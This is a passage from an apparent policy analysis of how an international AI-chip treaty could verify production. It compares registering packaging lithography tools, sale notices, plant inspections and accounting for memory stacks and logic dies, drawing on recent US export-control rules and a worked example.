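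Chinese buyers have already exploited this kind of uncertainty. Industry sources told CSIS that SMIC, Huawei and the memory maker YMTC obtained American equipment through shell companies and partner firms that deceived the exporters. SemiAnalysis argued that most non-lithography tools for 7-nanometre chips could plausibly be used for 28-nanometre production too, which makes a false declaration about how a tool will be used hard to disprove. A false declaration about an i-line tool would be even harder to disprove, because sensor and power-chip makers have good reasons to buy one.

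The United States has also abandoned one attempt to separate the two stages by use. It requires a licence for many goods sent to China to develop or make chipmaking equipment, and a note formerly limited this control to front-end equipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security removed the limit in December 2024. It wanted exporters not to have to work out which stage the equipment was for, and it wanted to reduce the risk that goods supposedly for back-end equipment would go into front-end equipment.

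That change concerned supplies for toolmakers, so it did not restrict the sale of finished steppers to packaging plants. The distinction was difficult to enforce. SMEE, for example, makes both packaging steppers and front-end machines and could use some of the same parts in either. The bureau invited companies to name types of equipment with no front-end use, which makes narrower exemptions possible. Lithography tools would rarely qualify, because a packaging stepper can also print sensors.

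Monitoring how equipment is used is possible but takes a lot of paperwork. The December 2024 rule lets approved Chinese fabs that don't make advanced chips buy some older equipment. The exporter must notify the bureau 45 days before shipment, report the installation within 30 days, and confirm every year that the fab isn't using the equipment for advanced chips. The bureau expected 714 such filings a year, although only one company was eligible at first.

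### The plant

A treaty could instead require an entry for every lithography tool in a plant that makes interposers or joins processors to HBM. This would cover all the machines that are hard to classify, including panel tools and mask aligners, without a list of technical limits. A sensor factory with an XT:260 would not have to declare it.

Drafters would still have to define a plant. US controls treat each building as a separate facility, but the December 2024 rule added a warning about physically connected buildings. If a company makes advanced chips in one building, the exporter must treat the connected building as an advanced fab too, unless the exporter can show otherwise. The exporter can also ask the bureau for an opinion. A treaty with a similar provision could extend a front-end registry to a packaging line joined to the fab by a corridor, but not to an OSAT on its own site.

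The more serious weakness is that the duty to register begins only when a machine enters such a plant. If a company buys a stepper for a sensor factory and then moves it to a secret packaging line, nobody has a record to follow up. Under a technical definition, the maker would have reported the stepper when it was sold, and inspectors visiting the sensor factory could ask where it had gone.

### What the United States controlled instead

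The December 2024 rule tightened controls on packaging. It added two kinds of etching machine, design software for multi-chip packages, and HBM, but no packaging steppers.

One of the etchers cuts the holes for TSVs. It is controlled if it can make holes at least ten times as deep as they are wide, remove more than 7 micrometres of silicon a minute, and keep the depth within 2 per cent across the wafer. The other etcher exposes the TSVs from the back of a thinned wafer, detecting when they appear and correcting for uneven grinding. CSIS says the bureau was trying to leave TSV equipment for older chips unrestricted.

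A depth-to-width ratio of ten to one is a sensible place for the line, since a hole 5 micrometres wide through a 50-micrometre-thick memory die has that ratio. Lightmatter's interposer has holes more than twelve times as deep as they are wide, so making it would also require an etcher that meets this part of the test. Advanced packaging needs unusually deep holes but only ordinary patterns, so etching tools are easier than lithography tools to divide by capability.

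The rule controls HBM by its bandwidth density, the rate at which a stack can transfer data divided by its area. The limit is 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre, and the Bureau of Industry and Security said every HBM stack then in production exceeded it. Each of the eight stacks in Nvidia's B300 supplies about 1,000 gigabytes a second. With a footprint of 11 by 11 millimetres, each stack has a bandwidth density of about 8.3, roughly four times the limit. The limit applies whether or not the memory follows the industry standard for HBM.

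The limit of 3.3 that CSIS gives is the ceiling for an exemption. The exemption lets companies based in the United States or certain allied countries send less capable HBM to packaging plants in China under strict conditions. If the plant is not American or allied, it must send the finished packages back, and the exporter must count the stacks in them. A difference of more than 1 per cent between the number sent and the number returned must be explained or reported.

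A later rule change, in January 2025, also used a packaging feature to define a chip. Though mainly about due diligence, it made having more than 3,000 TSVs in a die one of the tests for advanced DRAM.

### The burden on other industries

The broadest technical definitions would cover far more irrelevant machines than relevant ones. TSMC's CoWoS lines need an estimated 33 to 67 of the slower steppers, or 1 to 3 per cent of the 2,500 Canon i-line machines assumed earlier for illustration. Even if including HBM and other packaging companies tripled that number, more than nine in ten registered machines would have nothing to do with accelerators.

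The other owners work in many industries. Canon (2024) links demand for the FPA-3030i6 to power devices, which control electric current. Canon's *FPA-6300ES6a* lists microprocessors and colour filters as uses for an earlier KrF scanner. Not all packaging plants are relevant either, since Canon introduced the FPA-5520iV to meet demand for smaller chips in mobile devices.

Defining the registry's scope by wafer size could reduce the burden. The House Select Committee on the CCP, a US congressional committee on competition with China, wants country-wide controls on all equipment that can process 300-millimetre wafers. It found that controls on named companies had not worked well enough, partly because Chinese firms disguised who was buying. A registry with the same threshold would include Canon's packaging stepper and leave out the FPA-3030i6, which takes wafers of up to 200 millimetres. But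 it would still cover most modern chip production, and it would need separate wording for panels.

The table compares the four definitions on the difficult cases. The resolution column assumes a limit of 600 nanometres under the US formula.

| Machine | Resolution | Wavelength below 400 nm | Declared for packaging | Located in a packaging plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XT:260 | Covered | Covered | Depends on the buyer's declaration | Covered only there |
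| i-line PAS 5500 moved from a fab | Covered | Covered | Only if the owner reports the change | Covered after the move |
| Canon's 2026 KrF scanner | Covered | Covered | Depends on the buyer's declaration | Covered only there |
| Maskless writer | Formula doesn't fit | Depends on the light source | Usually covered | Covered only there |
| Other users affected | Most chipmakers | Most chipmakers | Few | Mainly phone-chip packaging |

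The burden of a broad definition depends on what the treaty requires of each owner. At recent sales rates, ASML and Canon could together report every machine they sell in about 550 short records a year. Regular inspections of thousands of sensor and power-chip lines would cost much more and expose trade secrets for little benefit.

A treaty could therefore use two definitions together. Toolmakers would report every sale or known transfer of a machine that prints patterns smaller than 2.5 micrometres on any substrate, with no lower limit. Only plants that make interposers or package HBM would have to file full entries for their packaging tools and accept visits. This would place little burden on other industries and let inspectors trace new machines, but it would start without records of most of the old steppers already in use.

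## Registering tools compared with monitoring plants, memory and dies

A treaty body would learn more about accelerator production by counting the logic dies and memory stacks that enter packaging plants than by listing the plants' lithography tools. But a count covers only the plants and parts that countries declare. Records of tool sales would cost little and could help inspectors find a hidden plant.

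### What treaty proposals say about packaging

Article VI of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues explicitly covers the packaging stage. A technical body would track AI chips from fabrication to a declared data centre, and would monitor HBM, logic, testing, packaging and assembly. Any plant it could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The article's notes name EUV machines as a key input, but neither the article nor the notes mention packaging-stage lithography. An annex would define the facilities and hardware to monitor, so drafters could still add packaging tools there.

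Article VI would also require the whole Executive Council, initially the United States and China, to agree to any sale of AI chipmaking equipment between members. Equipment for other advanced chips could be sold freely. A packaging stepper can work on accelerators or phone processors, so a buyer could escape the restriction by saying the stepper was for phones.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes tracing the supply chain from components to users. The proposed measures include tracking critical equipment, a global registry of computing hardware, a chain of custody for chips and identity checks on buyers. The outline of these measures does not specify which equipment is critical, so it is unclear whether packaging steppers would be included.

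Koopmanschap and Barten argue that governments can track new accelerators because TSMC dominates CoWoS, three firms make HBM, and only a handful of fabs and packaging plants need monitoring. That number is growing as ASE, Amkor and UMC expand.

Koopmanschap and Barten argue for tracking equipment because of the risk of secret fabs. They consider a secret fab for frontier chips infeasible today, but expect this to change as the computing needed for a violation falls. A country that already has dies and memory could build a secret packaging line much more easily, because the line needs only a few ordinary steppers. Their argument therefore applies to packaging sooner than to fabs, although they do not mention packaging lithography.

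They also sort the measures in eight proposals into categories. Six proposals would track chip production, three would inspect fabs and two would control exports of fab equipment, but no category is a register of tools. Their table lists a 2025 proposal by Harack and colleagues under production tracking and fab inspections. Those labels are too broad to show whether Harack and colleagues considered packaging lithography.

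### Registering tools or reporting their sales

Full registration of packaging tools would be most useful against a country that had stockpiled dies and memory, because its packaging steppers might be the only lithography machines it was still using. Registration would also make violations simple to prove, since inspectors who found an unlisted stepper in a warehouse would not have to show what it had been printing.

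The main problem is that a secret line needs only one or two steppers, which even a nearly complete registry could miss. A registry would make cheating harder, because the violator would have to avoid both the open market and the maker's engineers, but not much harder for a government that can hide hundreds of thousands of dies.

A treaty could instead rely on makers to report new sales and any transfers they know of, naming the machine, the buyer and the destination. This suits steppers better than the unanimous approval in Article VI. The Executive Council could plausibly vote on 65 EUV machines a year, but not on several hundred steppers, most of them going to factories with no connection to AI.

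Notices would not cover the old steppers already in use. That gap should narrow as packaging plants move to panels, larger interposers and hybrid bonding, which favour new equipment. But a country that stayed with today's package designs could keep using an old stepper for decades.

The notices would be most useful as leads. If a company with no known product bought a packaging scanner, a bonder and a wafer grinder within a few months, inspectors would have good reason to visit.

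### Inspecting packaging plants

Logic and memory first come together at the packaging plant, so inspectors there can count accelerators directly. Article VI would allow the Executive Council to cap yearly production of AI chips, and enforcing the cap would require such a count. A list of steppers gives only a very loose upper limit on production, since lithography probably isn't the slowest step in packaging.

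There are few plants to visit. A US list drawn up in January 2025 names 24 trusted packaging companies, several of which mainly test chips. A treaty body might have to cover a few dozen sites, allowing for Chinese plants and companies with more than one site. Scher and colleagues note that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant. The same staffing at 50 packaging plants would take 100 inspectors.

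Arms control offers one model for such inspections, though it needs adapting. Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, American and Soviet inspectors could watch the gates of former missile factories for thirteen years. They could weigh any departing vehicle big enough to carry a relevant missile, and X-ray some of them, but could not enter the factory. Gate checks would work badly for accelerators, which fit in a coat pocket. A plant that makes a million a year could probably ship each day's output, about 2,700, in one van.

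Inspectors would therefore need to count inside the plant. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors nuclear sites with more than 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and over 23,000 seals. It also advises on the design of new facilities to make inspections easier and cheaper. TSMC is building packaging plants quickly enough that similar early advice could affect much of its future capacity.

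Packaging companies would object that inspectors could learn trade secrets. A plant may handle chips for several competing designers, and its yield, the share of packages that work, is among its most closely guarded figures. Inspectors would need counts at the parts store, the end of the bonding line, the scrap store and the loading dock, but not the chip designs or machine settings. Those counts would reveal the yield, so a treaty would have to limit who could see them.

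The more serious weakness is that inspectors would visit only the plants they know about. Even a complete ban on new AI chips would still require visits because, as Scher and colleagues point out, someone would have to confirm that the remaining plants made only other products.

### How US rules use packaging companies

The United States already gives packaging companies a formal role in establishing what a chip is. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created this role in its rule *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which took effect that January. The House Select Committee on China (2026) traces the rule to the TSMC dies that reached Huawei after Sophgo, a Chinese design firm, ordered them as if for its own products.

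A fab can't easily catch this kind of deception alone. BIS gives the example of a customer who orders a die just below the legal limit and hires another company to build it into a more powerful package. Working out a chip's performance from its design file can be difficult, and a contract may forbid the fab from analysing the file. BIS therefore chose two facts that are harder to misrepresent: the process used, which the fab knows, and the number of transistors in the package, which the fab and packaging company can work out together.

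The rule applies to logic chips made in a 16/14-nanometre process or anything more advanced. When a fab or packaging company exports one, BIS presumes that it is an AI chip for data centres, which requires a licence. As first written, the rule offered three ways to overcome the presumption:

1. The designer is on an approved list of 33 companies, such as Nvidia and Apple, or has "authorized" status. Authorized designers are based in Taiwan or one of a group of trusted countries and agree to provide information about themselves.
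2. The fab packages the chip itself, outside Macau and countries under a US arms embargo (which include China), and attests that the package is below a transistor limit.
3. One of the 24 approved packaging companies packages the chip and makes the same attestation.

The limit is 30 billion transistors, but for packages without HBM it rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. An earlier warning threshold was 50 billion transistors plus HBM, but BIS found that chips with fewer transistors could still exceed its performance limits.

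Companies estimate the count for each die from its size:

approximate transistor count = transistors per square millimetre for the process × die area

Suppose a process fits 100 million transistors into a square millimetre. A die of 160 square millimetres then has about 16 billion transistors, well below the limit, but a package containing two of these dies has about 32 billion, which is above it. The fab might see only an order for small dies, while the packaging company would see that two go into each package.

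The rule is a good precedent for classifying chips but a poor one for counting them. It requires quarterly reports, but only from fabs and only on chips for authorized designers. Each report names the designer, the products and the quantity sold, and includes a questionnaire for spotting suspicious customers. Fabs do not report on approved designers, which include Nvidia, AMD and Google's parent company, so BIS does not get a count of most accelerators. The packaging company attests to what a package contains but does not have to say how many packages it made or scrapped.

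BIS expected the paperwork to be light, with 375 more licence applications a year and 1,704 other submissions that would take 385 hours in total. That is less than 14 minutes for each of the other submissions, which seems optimistic when some involve vetting a customer.

The due-diligence rule's legal standing became unclear in May 2025, when BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule. That separate set of controls contained the worldwide licence requirement behind the presumption. In August 2026 the chairman of the House Select Committee on China asked BIS to confirm that the due-diligence rule still applied. To the committee's knowledge, TSMC and other foundries had followed it throughout.

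BIS rewrote part of the rule in November with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which formally ended the AI Diffusion Rule and narrowed the ways to overcome the presumption. A Korean trade newspaper article, *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), explains that attestations from fabs and packaging companies no longer count if the chip's designer, or its ultimate parent, is based in China, Russia or another country of concern. The same now applies if either is based in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. 이 says the aim is to stop Chinese-owned companies in Southeast Asia from dividing an AI chip into parts that each stay below the limit.

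Packaging companies can still attest for designers from other countries. The new version took effect on 19 November and BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), so the details may change. After 31 December 2026, a designer will keep authorized status for only 180 days after applying for the approved list. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) postponed this cut-off from April.

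The November change suggests that a treaty should not rely on attestations alone. The US government vetted the 24 companies itself, yet it no longer accepts their attestations about the customers it trusts least. Inspectors would need to check the figures from a packaging company in a rival country.

### Keeping accounts of memory and dies

HBM is the easier of the two parts to track, because few firms make it and nearly all of it goes into accelerators. Memory makers would report the serial number of each stack they sold, and packaging plants would report each stack they received. Stacks that went to a secret packaging line would appear as sales without a matching receipt, whichever steppers the line used.

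Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors could recognise AI chips partly by their large amount of HBM. HBM accounts would miss designs that avoid it, such as Huawei's 950PR, but these designs usually give up memory bandwidth, so the accounts would still restrict most of the accelerators best suited to serving large models.

Accounting for logic dies leaves no such gap, because every accelerator has at least one. It would also reveal dies diverted from a declared fab, which a list of scanners cannot do. Tracking every die would be difficult, though, because the same fabs print enormous numbers of phone and PC processors. A treaty could track only dies above a certain transistor count, as the US rule does with packages. Designers could then divide a large processor into smaller dies, so packaging plants would also have to report any package whose dies together exceeded the limit.

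Neither account would include parts that a country hid before the treaty began. Makers' old sales records would help check the opening declarations. TSMC's records, for example, should give a much better figure for Huawei's stock of dies than outside estimates.

The best time to count accelerators is before they leave the packaging plant, because they are harder to trace afterwards. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could link only 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them.

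### A worked example

Suppose a plant packages one model of accelerator, with two logic dies and eight HBM stacks. At the end of the year, inspectors calculate what is missing for each kind of part:

unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − parts in finished packages − parts in scrap − closing stock

Parts still on the production line count as stock. The figures in the table are invented, but the number of finished packages is consistent with a yield of about 95 per cent.

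| | Logic dies | HBM stacks |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 100,000 | 400,000 |
| Received during the year | 2,000,000 | 8,000,000 |
| In 950,000 finished packages | 1,900,000 | 7,600,000 |
| In 40,000 failed packages counted by inspectors | 80,000 | 320,000 |
| Damaged before bonding | 3,000 | 10,000 |
| Closing stock | 97,000 | 390,000 |
| Unaccounted for | 20,000 | 80,000 |

The missing parts are enough for 10,000 accelerators. Exactly four stacks are missing for each missing die, the same ratio as in a finished package, which suggests that whole packages have disappeared. Random recording errors would be unlikely to produce this ratio. If only stacks were missing, inspectors might instead suspect a secret line with its own supply of dies.

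The plant might reply that it threw away another 10,000 failed packages before anyone counted them, which would bring the failures to 50,000 out of a million and the yield to 95 per cent. If it had instead finished those packages and sold them secretly, the true yield would be 96 per cent. An inspector who saw only the declared yield would have no reason to doubt either figure.

Inspectors don't know a plant's true yield, which can change by several percentage points as engineers fix problems. At a plant with a yield near 75 per cent, like Huawei's for the 910C, an error of 5 points would be hard to spot and could hide 50,000 accelerators for every million packages started. Chance adds much less uncertainty. If each package had an independent 5 per cent risk of failing, the number of failures in a million would typically vary by about 218 (the square root of 1,000,000 × 0.05 × 0.95), so a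 gap of even 1,000 between expected and actual failures would be very unusual.

The remedy is to make the plant keep every failed package until inspectors have counted it and watched its destruction. Scher and colleagues already propose this for broken chips. A plant could try to fill its scrap store with dummies, but a small sample would probably expose them. If a fraction f of the packages are fake and inspectors cut open n of them at random, then:

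chance of missing every fake = (1 − f)ⁿ

If 10,000 of 50,000 failed packages were dummies, inspectors who opened 14 would have a 4 per cent chance of finding none. If 500 were dummies, they would need to open about 300 for similar confidence.

The fab needs the same treatment, because it can hide good dies by reporting them as defective. Suppose it prints 2.5 million dies and reports that 80 per cent work, when the true figure is 81 per cent. It has concealed 25,000 dies, enough for 12,500 accelerators. Low yields make this easier. At the 20 per cent yield that CSIS gives for SMIC in early 2025, a fab must print 10 million dies to get 2 million good ones, and underreporting the yield by one percentage point would hide 100,000 dies, enough for 50,000 accelerators.

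The gap a treaty can tolerate depends on what it is trying to prevent. The plant in the example is missing exactly 1 per cent of the stacks it received, which is just within the tolerance in US controls on HBM sent to China for packaging. But Scher and colleagues would require monitoring for any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s. Even if each missing accelerator were only as powerful as an H100, the plant's shortfall would be 625 times that limit. A tolerance of 0.1 per cent would still allow 1,000 accelerators to go missing from a plant of this size each year.

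A treaty with such a low threshold would therefore have to treat every missing serial number as a discrepancy. This is more realistic for dies and stacks, which are separate objects, than for nuclear material, which inspectors have to weigh and sample. Under Article VI, a plant that could not account for its parts might have to stop production, so its owner would have a strong reason to keep good records.

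### Comparing the five options

The table compares the options for a treaty that includes all the main producing countries. The ratings for cost and intrusion are judgements, since no government has tried any of these options on this scale.

| Option | Best at detecting | Number of sites or objects | Intrusion on trade secrets | Cost | Effect of new processes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full registration of packaging tools | Unlisted tools, once inspectors find them | Probably thousands of machines, most unrelated to AI | Low for the list, high if inspectors visit every owner | High | Needs new definitions for panel and maskless tools |
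| Notices of new tool sales | Purchases for undeclared packaging lines | Several hundred notices a year | Low | Low | Covers more of the tools in use as old machines retire |
| Inspection of packaging plants | Undeclared output at known plants | Probably a few dozen sites | High | Moderate | Must extend to fabs if they take over bonding |
| HBM accounts | Diverted stacks and secret lines that use them | 8 million stacks per million accelerators, from a few makers | Moderate | Moderate | Weaken if designers adopt other memory |
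| Logic-die accounts | Dies diverted from declared fabs, whatever their memory | 2 million good dies per million accelerators in the example, plus rejects | High | High | Last longest, though size limits need updating |
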